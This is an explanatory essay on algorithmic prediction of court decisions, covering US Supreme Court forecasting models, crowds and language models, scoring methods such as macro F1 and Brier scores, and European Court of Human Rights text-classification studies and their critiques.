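# Predicting court decisions by algorithm and judging well

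## How courts are forecast and how a judge can be assessed

Legal judgment prediction means forecasting how a court will decide a case, usually with a statistical model. People made such forecasts long before they used computers to do it. Newspapers, law reviews and television pundits predict the rulings of the United States Supreme Court every year, but Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, observed that the quality of these predictions was unclear. In 2004, a team of political scientists and lawyers published the first well-known contest between an algorithm and legal experts. Since 2016, other researchers have tried to predict the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, counted 171 papers published in less than ten years.

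A program that reliably reproduces a judge's rulings might also be able to do the judge's job, and perhaps do it well. That depends on what forecasters and judges are each trying to get right.

### One case, two questions

A robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Surveillance footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, and the police had little other evidence. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied the records without names, the officers narrowed the list, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. Chatrie asked the courts to exclude the evidence, arguing that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court heard argument in *Chatrie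 v. United States* (2026) on April 27 and ruled on June 29.

For those nine weeks, forecasters were trying to predict what the Court would do. They could use any evidence that tends to go with votes, such as how the justices had voted before, whom they questioned hard and which side seemed to be struggling. After the oral argument, an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described the justices as leaning towards allowing geofence warrants, while Totenberg (2026), in *Privacy and law enforcement clash*, thought they were divided. Chatrie won by six votes to three (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, uses the case as an example of an oral argument that suggested the wrong outcome.

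That is a little unfair to the Associated Press. The Court held that acquiring the data was a search, but it left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant made the search reasonable, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains. Police may still continue to use such warrants. A forecast has to answer an exact question before anyone can mark it right or wrong.

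The justices had to decide whether the police had conducted a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court had held that police search a person when they obtain the records of which cell sites that person's phone connected to. The majority in *Chatrie* reasoned that this applies even more strongly to Google's records, which place a phone within about twenty metres and log its location some 720 times a day. Cell-site records place it within a sector of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, and log it 101 times a day. The government argued that a short stretch of data should not count, and that Chatrie had shared it with Google voluntarily. The majority rejected both arguments. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

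That dispute is not about how the justices tend to vote. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote for the majority, could not have given as a reason that five colleagues were likely to agree. A forecaster, however, could have predicted "six to three for Chatrie" in May without having to take a view on cell sites.

The earlier rulings in the case also reached the same result for different reasons. The trial court found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence under an exception for police who act in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed because it found that no search had taken place. The full appeals court then split evenly on that question and affirmed in one sentence. A table of outcomes would show three identical losses for Chatrie, even though the grounds were incompatible.

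### From petition to ruling

A case normally reaches the Supreme Court when the party that lost in the lower court, the petitioner, asks for a writ of certiorari, an order to send up the record for review. The Court can usually refuse, and four of the nine justices must vote to take a case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) lists 3,856 filings but only 73 argued cases for the term that began in October 2024.

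How justices choose their cases matters a great deal to forecasters. Justices have little reason to take up a case they think the lower court got right, so they tend to accept cases they suspect it got wrong. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) gives this as the reason votes to reverse outnumber votes to affirm. Feldman puts the petitioner's historical success rate at 66 percent or more.

Once the U.S. Supreme Court accepts a case, both sides file written briefs, and outsiders with an interest may file their own. There is no jury, and no witnesses testify. According to the Court's *The Court and Its Procedures*, the justices work from the briefs and the record of the earlier proceedings, then hear oral argument, normally thirty minutes a side. Lawyers spend most of that time answering the justices' questions, so forecasters study the transcripts.

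The justices then meet in private and vote, the chief justice first and the newest member last. According to the U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, a member of the majority then writes the opinion of the Court. A justice who accepts the result but not the reasons may write a concurring opinion, and those who disagree may dissent. Now and then a justice changes sides after reading the drafts, and in a close case that can turn a dissent into the majority opinion. No ruling is official until the Court releases it.

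Forecasters record each of the Court's decisions as either an affirmance, which leaves the lower court's decision in place, or a reversal. They record each justice's vote the same way. They count *Chatrie* as a reversal and leave out everything the Court left open.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, most of them from individuals who have already tried the courts of their own country. The Court considers whether each application is admissible, for instance whether the applicant has used the remedies available at home and applied in time. Most applications fail at this stage. If an application survives the first sift, the Court communicates it to the state, which means that it notifies the government and asks for a written reply. The judges often settle admissibility and the substance of the complaint together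 at the end. Their judgment states, for each article at issue, whether there was a violation.

For some communicated cases, the Court publishes a summary of the facts, drawn from the applicant's submissions, before it has decided anything. Medvedeva and McBride point out that an applicant could feed this summary to a model and use the forecast in deciding whether to settle, but that the summary comes too late to help anyone decide whether to apply.

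### Training and testing a model

A predictive model learns from past cases. Each case has inputs, which are the facts the model may use, and a label, which is the recorded verdict. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs for a large batch of cases, the training set, come close to the labels. The researchers then run the model on a test set of cases not used in training and compare its outputs with the court's verdicts.

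Stiglitz's recent model estimates the probability that each Supreme Court justice will vote to reverse in a new case. Language models first extract the legal stakes of the case and the pattern of each justice's questions to each side from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, and the results go into a structured file. Stiglitz further trained an existing language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on these files paired with about nine thousand votes by individual justices across roughly a thousand decisions.

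Stiglitz combines the nine justices' probabilities into one forecast by simulation. Each of many runs draws nine votes at random according to the probabilities and records which side has the majority. If each justice had an independent 60 percent chance of voting to reverse, the Court would reverse about 73 percent of the time. Real justices influence one another, so independence is only a simplifying assumption here. Feldman notes that a model can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the winner. For example, if the Court reverses five to four, a model that gets only one of the five majority votes wrong will predict the wrong outcome.

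The test cases should be later than the training cases. A common shortcut is to set cases aside at random, but then the model trains on cases from the same term as the ones it has to predict. Stiglitz explains that cases in one term are decided under similar conditions, such as the Court's relations with the president, the public mood and how well the justices are getting on. A model trained on half of the 2024 rulings has information about those conditions that someone forecasting 2024 from 2023 lacks. Stiglitz therefore trained on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested on 2024. The inputs should also be limited to information that existed before the ruling, because anything later is leakage. Medvedeva and McBride recommend the strictest version, which is to collect forecasts for pending cases and check them once the courts have ruled.

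Testing a model on future terms has drawbacks. When the Court changes, such as when a new justice arrives, patterns from older terms stop holding. A single term also has fewer than sixty cases. Even with sixty, a model that would be right 75 percent of the time over the long run can easily score anywhere from 64 to 86 percent by luck.

### What the scores measure

An invented court decides 100 cases and reverses in 70. A rule that always answers "reverse" matches the court in 70 cases, and it would also have been right about *Chatrie*. The share of cases in which the answer equals the label is the agreement score, which most papers call accuracy. Because the rule ignores the case, its 70 percent is a baseline that a model has to beat before anyone should credit it with knowing something.

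Now suppose a model identifies 55 of the 70 reversals and 15 of the 30 affirmances. It also agrees with the court in 70 cases. Yet it can pick out half of the affirmances, and the rule cannot pick out any. Macro F1 is a score that brings this difference to light. For each kind of outcome, work out precision (of the cases where the model gave this answer, how many were right) and recall (of the cases that really ended this way, how many the model found). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

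F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. The rule of always predicting reversal has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1 on reversals, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 on affirmances is zero.

| | Always "reverse" | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals found, of 70 | 70 | 55 |
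| Affirmances found, of 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Agreement score | 70% | 70% |
| F1, reversals | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| F1, affirmances | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Neither score takes account of confidence, though lawyers do. Medvedeva and McBride remark that lawyers rarely give a client a bare "win" or "lose", and hedge what they do say. For numerical forecasts, confidence can be checked by calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If the rule's "reverse" means certainty, the rule is badly calibrated, because only 70 percent of the cases end in reversal. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of reversal in all 100 cases is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling one case from another. Another forecaster might be perfectly calibrated and more useful to a client by giving 90 percent to fifty cases, of which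 45 end in reversal, and 50 percent to the other fifty, of which 25 do.

The Brier score distinguishes all three. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a reversal counted as 1 and an affirmance as 0. Lower scores are better. The certain rule scores 0.30, the uniform 70 percent forecast scores 0.21, and the forecaster who sorts the cases scores 0.17.

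### Standards for a judge

All of these scores compare an answer with a label, and the label is whatever the court did. Someone assessing the judge who produced the label needs other standards. Five come up again and again:

- The result should be correct in law. The judge has to find the rule that governs the case and apply it properly to the facts. At the very top of the system this gets difficult, since the Supreme Court, as Stiglitz says, is in a meaningful sense making law when it decides.
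- The reasons should be sound. Medvedeva and McBride expect a judge's explanation to connect the facts and the law to the conclusion, to state the law accurately and to reason well. A judge can reach the right result by a bad argument, and lower courts will then have the bad argument to follow.
- The hearing should be fair. Each side gets to put its case and answer the other's, before someone with no stake in who wins. American federal judges swear to do "equal right to the poor and to the rich".
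- Decisions should be consistent, so that like cases come out alike whoever the judge is. Otherwise people cannot plan around the law.
- The result should be just. This is a separate demand from the first, because a law can be bad. In *Chatrie* it might mean weighing a man who pleaded guilty to robbery against the privacy of everyone else whose phone was near the building.

People disagree about how much weight each of these criteria should have. Some hold that a judge who correctly applies an unjust statute has judged well, and that the legislature should fix the statute. Others count the injustice against the judge. Consistency and correctness also conflict when an earlier court made a mistake. A judge who follows the precedent repeats the error, while one who corrects it treats the current litigant differently from the earlier one.

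## Forecasting the United States Supreme Court

A forecaster can ignore all five of those standards. For the term that began in October 2002, two political scientists and two law professors tried to predict every case the Supreme Court heard, using a statistical model that contained almost no law and a panel of 83 specialists, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice. The model picked the winners more accurately than the panel, as Ruger, Kim and colleagues reported in *The supreme court forecasting project* (2004).

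### Six facts about a case

*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the same contest and explains how the model worked. The model used six facts about each case: the federal circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner (such as an employer or the United States), the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. Its training data were the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together.

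The model was a set of eleven classification trees. A classification tree is a chain of simple tests that ends in a prediction, and a program builds it by finding the tests that best sort past cases. One tree predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal, and another predicted whether it would be unanimously conservative. If exactly one of these predictions was yes, it became the forecast. Otherwise, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and those votes determined the forecast.

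The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor began with the direction of the lower court's ruling. If that ruling was liberal, the tree predicted a vote to reverse without considering anything else. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), an appeals court had upheld the use of race in admissions to the University of Michigan's law school, which counts as a liberal ruling, so the tree predicted that O'Connor would reverse. She voted to affirm. *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), which concerned undergraduate admissions at the same university, had the same characteristics, so the tree again predicted a vote to reverse, this time correctly. O'Connor treated the cases differently because the law school assessed applicants one by one, while the undergraduate college added a fixed number of points for race, a difference that none of the six facts records.

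The experts could take account of it. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, could consult anything else, and predicted only cases in their own fields. Both the experts and the algorithm made their forecasts before oral argument.

The model got 51 of 68 cases right, or 75 percent, while the experts got 59 percent of their 171 predictions right. The two were about equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 67 percent for the model and 68 percent for the experts. Much of the gap on cases comes from the ideological middle of the Court. The experts were worse at predicting O'Connor than any other justice, and her vote often settled the outcome. They were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose votes decided the outcome less often.

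The result is less lopsided than it sounds. Each case had between two and three experts on average. Counting their majority view as a single forecast, the experts were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in seven, which is 66 percent right if ties are excluded. Martin and colleagues also filled in the ties at the experts' usual success rate, which gives 65 percent. If the model and the experts were equally accurate, a gap that size between them would still appear about one time in four. Because of a software bug, the forecasts first posted on the project's website also did not match what the trees implied. The researchers later replaced them, so the forecasts were not fixed in advance quite as strictly as they should have been.

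The experts did clearly better than the model in one area, which the researchers call judicial power. These cases are mostly narrow procedural disputes. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* (2003), for example, the Court had to decide whether a statute that lets workers sue in state court also stops the employer from moving the suit to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a five-to-four reversal. There were only eight such cases, but the pattern makes sense. The wording of the statute and the earlier rulings, which the experts had read, probably matter more when few people outside the courts care about the answer.

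### Predicting the ninth vote from the other eight

In 2011, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo presented a method that infers how one justice voted in a case without a description of the dispute. It uses the other eight justices' votes in that case and the way the nine have grouped in the past.

A crude rule predicts that each justice will vote with the majority of the other eight, and uses a coin toss when those eight split evenly. Applied to the vote margins that Stiglitz lists for the term that began in October 2024, it gets about 79 percent of votes right. The rule is always right in unanimous cases, which made up 23 of the 54 listed.

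A method that predicts some justices' votes from the others' can't be used to forecast a case, because all the votes come out together. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* rejects the method for that reason. The method still helps in interpreting every vote-level score below, because it shows that the nine votes in a case are far from independent. A model can learn a lot from which justices tend to vote together, without any information about the case.

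### Two centuries, one term at a time

The trees of 2002 worked only for one set of nine justices, who stopped sitting together in 2005. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman wanted a model that could handle any term, whoever was on the bench. They used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, each built from a random part of the data and a random selection of the inputs. The forecast is the average over all the trees, which reduces the effect of any chance pattern that a single tree may fit.

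To predict each term, the program trained on all earlier terms and no others. It repeated this year by year from 1816 to 2015. By the end, the training table had about 250,000 rows, one for each justice's vote in each case, and 1,501 columns. Many columns held the same sort of facts as in 2002, in finer detail. Others summarised behaviour, such as how often a justice had voted to reverse or had dissented, and how far the ruling under review lay to the left or right of the justice's usual position.

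The model correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of justices' votes. How good that is depends on the baseline. Always guessing "reverse" does well today, but it would have scored only about 40 percent across the two centuries, because the Court affirmed in about 60 percent of cases. The researchers built a harder baseline, tuned with hindsight on the same cases it had to predict. Over the most recent hundred years, the model beat that baseline by nearly five percentage points, an advantage that is small but real, since it rests on thousands of cases.

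The model's inputs include the time that has passed between argument and decision, because the quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman defend this by noting that anyone following a pending case can see how long the Court has taken so far and update the forecast. That is fair, but a lawyer could not have the updated forecast on the day of the argument. Stiglitz retrained the random forest to predict the 2024 term and got 75 percent of cases right. When the inputs were limited to what was known at the time of argument, accuracy fell to 73 percent, the same as predicting reversal in every case that term.

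### Crowds

While working on the algorithm, Blackman also ran its main rival, FantasySCOTUS, an online league he launched in 2009 in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, drew on more than 600,000 predictions from over 7,000 participants. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman recalls that the best players got up to 85 percent of cases right, while the algorithm reached about 70 percent at its peak.

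The crowd as a whole correctly predicted 76 percent of 55 cases in the 2024 term, down from 83 percent the term before, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The seven-point drop, with largely the same justices on the bench, suggests that these figures are noisy.

Muzyka, the league's winner that term, was a master's student in political science from St. Petersburg with no legal training. His published score was 4,840 points out of 4,950, which at ten points a vote means he predicted 98 percent of votes correctly. That is so far above every other figure for this task that it deserves some suspicion. He listens to the oral arguments and pays particular attention to questions that help a lawyer. Justices press both sides on their weak points, he says, but they rarely ask helpful questions of the side they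 are going to vote against. When the argument leaves him unsure, he relies on a justice's earlier decisions and general philosophy. He finds technical questions about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional disputes, because the justices often have not made up their minds in the technical cases.

### A language model on the 2024 term

Stiglitz's language model, trained on the terms from 2010 to 2023, uses much of the information that Muzyka listens for. Stiglitz also reran the older methods on the same term, with small changes where the original design no longer fit. He trained a second version of the language model without information from oral argument.

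| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' trees, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The 82 percent is the best score on cases in the table, and Stiglitz presents it as the first time an algorithm has beaten the crowd. The score comes from only 56 cases, and the Court reversed in 41 of them. The model got 46 right, five more than it would have by always predicting reversal.

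The five-case lead comes from the nine cases in which the model predicted an affirmance, since everywhere else it gave the same answer as the rule. Seven of the nine were affirmances and two were reversals, for a net gain of five. If the model had no real ability to pick out affirmances and each of the nine predictions were a coin toss, it would still get seven or more right about 9 percent of the time. The standard error of the lead is about three cases. The 82 percent accuracy is also uncertain, because a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent would fit the result.

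The model's lead over the crowd is even smaller. Stiglitz breaks down both sets of results by the margin of the vote, and in the 54 cases listed, the model is right in 44 and the crowd in 42. The crowd is well ahead in predicting votes, but it has some advantages. Its members can read the commentary, watch how long the Court is taking, and wait until just before the ruling to predict, while the model's prediction is final when the argument ends.

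The model's probabilities are better evidence of skill than its yes-or-no answers. Its Brier score on cases is 0.16. A forecaster who knew the term's reversal rate in advance and gave every case a 73 percent chance of reversal would get a worse score, 0.20. When the model gave one side at least a 75 percent chance, that side always won. Its macro F1 is 0.73, against 0.42 for "always reverse". But it correctly predicted only seven of the fifteen affirmances. It missed *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

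Information about the rulings may also have leaked into the forecasts. The language model that Stiglitz trained was released in July 2024, before the term began, so it cannot have learned from the rulings. But Stiglitz used other, more advanced language models to extract the features of each case from the documents. If any of those had learned from text written after the rulings, their descriptions of a case might have hinted at its outcome. Forecasts of pending cases would rule this out, and Stiglitz has been posting them for the 2025 term.

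### What oral argument adds

Without oral argument, Stiglitz's model got 40 of the 56 cases right, one fewer than the "always reverse" rule. It departed from the rule seven times and was wrong four times. It still had the lower court's decision, the briefs, the issue, the parties and fourteen years of each justice's votes. On individual votes it beat the rule by five points, so it had learned something about the justices, but this did not help it predict more case outcomes correctly.

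Political scientists have often treated oral argument as a ceremony that changes few votes. Chief Justice John Roberts disagrees, and shortly after joining the Court he published a small study of 28 cases in which the side that got more questions lost 86 percent of the time. Stiglitz's comparison is more careful, because it measures how much oral argument adds to a model that already uses the rest of the case file. It does not settle whether argument changes anyone's mind, because a justice who decided weeks earlier may reveal that decision by asking hostile questions.

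Adding the argument data raised the model's accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, but hardly at all for Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. These results largely match the impressions of Muzyka, who finds Jackson and Sotomayor easy to read and Thomas and Barrett reserved. The exception is Alito, whom Muzyka also finds easy to read. Without the argument data, the model was right about Gorsuch only about 55 percent of the time, roughly the same as always predicting that he would vote to reverse.

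Sotomayor has taken the success of such forecasts as a criticism of the Court. "It shows we're way too predictable," she told law students in Alabama in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*, and she worried that the justices were not opening their minds to new ideas. Stiglitz's model predicted her votes and Jackson's best, at 86 percent each. But high accuracy in predicting case outcomes is weak evidence of closed minds, because most of it comes from the Court's habit of taking cases it suspects the lower court got wrong. Open-minded justices could choose cases the same way.

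### General-purpose models

Forecasting may no longer require a specially trained model. Haim and colleagues (2026), whose results Stiglitz summarises, gave the cases of the 2023 term to several general language models, which each predicted between 76 and 82 percent of outcomes correctly. The crowd scored 83 percent that term. The 2023 term ended in the summer of 2024, so a model's score is weak evidence of forecasting ability unless its training text stops before the rulings.

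Blackman writes that AI has "completely obliterated" his team's work, and that an agent can now predict a case far more accurately than their algorithm could after hours of preparation. He is surely right about the preparation time, and having to code each new case by hand was one reason he gave up on the algorithm. His claim about accuracy is harder to support from the published scores, which are only a few cases better than the old ones in any single term.

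In the most direct test so far, *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four general models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) predict every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. All four came out before the term opened, so none could have learned its rulings in training. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual scores overstated the models' ability, and that much of the accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' usual split between six conservatives and three liberals.

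That inflates a score. Suppose a model predicts that the conservatives will win a case six to three, and they win it nine to zero. The model has the winner right and six of the nine votes right, which is 67 percent, about as good as the trees of 2002. But it predicted an ideological split in a case where the justices all agreed. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models systematically predicted too many such splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow and often technical grounds.

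This seems to conflict with Stiglitz's finding that cases decided in June, which include most of the term's famous controversies, were the easiest to predict. Accuracy was 90 percent for those cases, compared with 67 percent for cases decided from March to May. Six-to-three decisions were also among the easiest. Both findings make sense if the models have learned the standard split very well but predict it too often. They would then do well when the Court divides in the usual way, but make mistakes when a charged case is decided on a point of procedure. Results from a term with many conventional splits would therefore overstate the models' general accuracy.

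The Economist built its forecaster, SCOTUSbot, on the idea that each justice has a stable character. It uses votes, speeches and writings to make what the magazine calls a digital twin of each justice, and then uses the nine twins to predict a case. In May 2026, *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) reported a forecast that the president would lose *Trump v. Barbara*, about the right to citizenship of children born in the United States, by eight votes to one. He did lose. Feldman cites the case as one in which the argument made the winner clear but not the coalition, and notes that reporters already thought the administration's chances were extremely low before the argument. Correctly predicting the winner of such a case is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

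### What the forecasts are made from

The inputs that have worked best are who sits on the Court, who appealed and from which court, whether the ruling under review was liberal or conservative, and how the justices treat each side's lawyer. In 2004, Martin and colleagues called their model "essentially nonlegal". Its most legal input was the issue area, and it did not use precedent, statutory text, or the Court's explanations for its earlier decisions. When the researchers asked the experts what had mattered to their predictions, large majorities rated the circuit and the identity of the parties, which made up three of the model's six inputs, as unimportant. The experts gave great weight to earlier Supreme Court opinions, and as a group they predicted that term's cases less accurately than the model did.

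Legal reasons may still matter to the justices, because a reason can decide a case even if it is of little use to a forecaster. The Supreme Court tends to take cases with respectable arguments on both sides, so even a lawyer who understands both may not know which one five justices will accept. Knowing that Thomas usually votes with Alito is cruder information, but it narrows the possibilities. The experts used both kinds of evidence, and about two-thirds of their survey answers rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important.

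Stiglitz's model uses more legal information than any of its predecessors. Its inputs describe the legal stakes of a case, including how adopting one rule over another would affect courts and other institutions. But a version with these inputs and no data from oral argument did no better at predicting case outcomes than always guessing "reverse". The model improved when it was given features such as how often each justice questioned each side, whether the questions were friendly or hostile, and who interrupted whom. Some of these features indirectly reflect legal reasoning, because a hostile question often contains the justice's objection to the argument. The model may be detecting some of the objection as well as the hostility, and comparing the two versions cannot separate these effects.

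Patrick Thompson was convicted of making false statements to a federal banking agency. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court had to decide whether the statute also covers statements that are misleading but true, and it held that it does not. Stiglitz's model had predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually unsympathetic to criminal defendants. Both voted for Thompson. In Stiglitz's view, their commitment to reading statutes by their exact words outweighed their usual leaning.

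## The European Court of Human Rights: forecasting a ruling or classifying a decided case

Supreme Court forecasters have worked mainly from information that existed before the ruling. A widely reported early study of the European Court of Human Rights instead used text that the Court published with its ruling. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues built a program that agreed with the Court in 79 percent of the cases they tested.

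### Counting phrases in 584 cases

Of the 584 cases, 250 concern Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment; 80 concern Article 6, the right to a fair trial; and 254 concern Article 8, which protects private and family life. For each article, the researchers took every English-language case with the rarer result and drew an equal number at random from the rest. The Court therefore found a violation in exactly half of the cases under each article, which sets the baseline at 50 percent.

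A Strasbourg judgment follows a fixed order, starting with the procedure so far and then the facts, which consist of the "circumstances of the case" and the relevant domestic law. The law section sets out each side's arguments and the Court's reasons, and the operative provisions at the end announce the result. Aletras and colleagues deleted the operative provisions and tested the other parts separately and together.

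To turn the text into numbers, the researchers removed very common words and counted sequences of one to four words, keeping the 2,000 most frequent. Each case became a list of 2,000 frequencies, which did not record grammar or the order in which the phrases appeared. The researchers also sorted the phrases into 30 topics by grouping those that tend to occur in the same cases. One topic for Article 6 contains language about national authorities that fail to carry out court judgments.

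The program that sorts the cases is a linear support vector machine. It gives every phrase or topic a weight and adds up a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x is the frequency of a phrase or topic in the case, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means "violation" and a negative one means "no violation". Training adjusts the weights so that the two kinds of case fall on opposite sides of zero, with as wide a gap between them as possible.

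The researchers divided the cases into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. With the best combination of inputs, the circumstances plus the topics, the model was right in 75 percent of cases for Article 3, 84 percent for Article 6 and 78 percent for Article 8. The Article 6 figure is based on only 80 cases, so it could easily be eight points too high or too low.

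Some of the weights fit the Court's case law. For example, language about long prison sentences counted against a violation of Article 3. But some correct classifications had little to do with the complaint. In *Buldan v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a person's death, the program correctly classified the case as no violation of Article 3. Such cases are mainly about Article 2, the right to life. Once the Court has dealt with that, it rarely examines Article 3 separately, so the label is little evidence of how the state treated anyone.

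Predictions based on the circumstances alone were right 76 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent for the law section. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. This support is weak, because 360 of the 584 cases had no law section, and a section missing from most cases will predict poorly however judges decide. The researchers explain that the section is missing when the Court finds a complaint inadmissible, which counts as no violation. But only 292 of the cases were non-violations, so inadmissibility cannot explain all the missing sections.

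### Who wrote the facts

The Court itself writes the circumstances section, and it publishes the section in the same document as the result. Aletras and colleagues say so openly. They accept that the Court's choice of facts reflects a view of which ones matter, and that the wording may even suit the preferred outcome. They used the section because they had no access to what the parties had submitted, and they call it a "(sometimes crude) proxy" for that material. They give three reasons for thinking the problem is limited:

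- The Court has little power to investigate facts, and usually relies on the findings of national courts that have already rejected the complaint.
- It cannot openly show bias, so it has to present the facts in neutral terms.
- The parties rarely dispute the facts as the judgment states them, only their legal significance.

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, were unconvinced and compared the exercise to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from the food that was on the judge's plate at the time. To the first reason, they reply that nobody has shown how far the Court's limited powers keep it from picking the helpful facts and leaving out the awkward ones. To the second, they reply that a court that has to look neutral may hide what influenced its decision. To the third, they reply that a forecaster needs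 to know how the parties described the facts before the judgment existed, and can't learn this from their later acceptance of the Court's version.

The first reason still has some force. A national court's findings predate the Strasbourg ruling, so they cannot reflect it, but the Strasbourg judges choose which findings to repeat. Suppose a prisoner complains of an overcrowded cell. The application might describe the heat, the insects, a rude guard and a lost parcel. A judgment that finds a violation will probably give the floor space per prisoner and the number of months, while one that finds no violation may mention the daily walk in the yard and a later move to a bigger cell. Both accounts can be accurate and neutral in tone, and a program that counts phrases could still tell them apart.

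Pasquale and Cashwell also object to the choice of cases. In 2015, the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Most of the rejected applications left no published text, so they are missing from the data. If the Court used such a program to decide which applications to hear first, as Aletras and colleagues suggest it might, the program would be sorting documents that look very different from the ones it learned from.

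They also argue, less convincingly, that with enough variables, such as the size of a judge's shirt buttons, anyone could find chance patterns that raise a score from 50 to 79 percent. That is true of the cases used in training, but the 79 percent comes from cases held back for testing, where chance patterns should fail. Testing on held-back cases does not protect against patterns that are real but legally irrelevant. The most predictive topic for Article 8 included the words "son" and "russian". If those words really were more common in past cases where the Court found a violation, they would help predict the held-back cases too, and a tool that used them to sort complaints might still move a Russian's complaint ahead of a Pole's for no legal reason.

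### Later cases and judges' surnames

In 2020, researchers at the University of Groningen repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They covered nine articles and used 1,942 cases for the three that Aletras and colleagues had studied, up from 584. They also left out the law section, because it can reveal the result. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, a later paper from the same group, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues write that the 2016 program's input still contained some of the Court's arguments that refer to the outcome. Without the law section, the Groningen program matched the Court's decision in 75 percent of cases on average, and in 77 percent for the original three articles. The latter figure is only two points below the 2016 score, so the most obvious references to the outcome probably did not account for most of the 2016 program's accuracy.

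The order of the cases mattered more. When the researchers trained the program on cases up to 2013 and tested it on later ones, the average for the three articles fell to between 58 and 68 percent, depending on the period. It was lowest when they trained only on cases up to 2005 and tested on 2016 and 2017, probably in part because that test had much less training data. A smaller training set does not explain the drop for the years just after 2013, because a random mix of years of the same size scored almost as well as the full set. The Court's case law and the disputes that reach it change over the years, and a random split does not show the effect of those changes.

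The group also tested a program given only the surnames of the judges who sat in each case, and it was right 65 percent of the time on average. The judge elected for the accused state always sits on the case, so the surnames also indicate which country is the defendant and roughly when the case was heard. Some states have far worse records than others on particular articles, so a program could reach 65 percent even if every judge would have voted the same way. The result therefore does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the outcome depends largely on who the judges are.

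*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) comes closer to isolating the judge's influence. It uses 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, a question on which the law gives judges wide discretion. Models trained on a single judge's rulings reached F1 scores as high as 0.93, while a general model scored 0.83 despite having 20 to 100 times as much training data. The single-judge models did not generalize to other judges. These results are consistent with judges having stable personal habits, but the models' inputs came from the decisions themselves. A judge who tends to decide a certain way may also tend to write up the facts a certain way, and a model trained on that judge alone can learn both habits.

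### The same cases before and after the ruling

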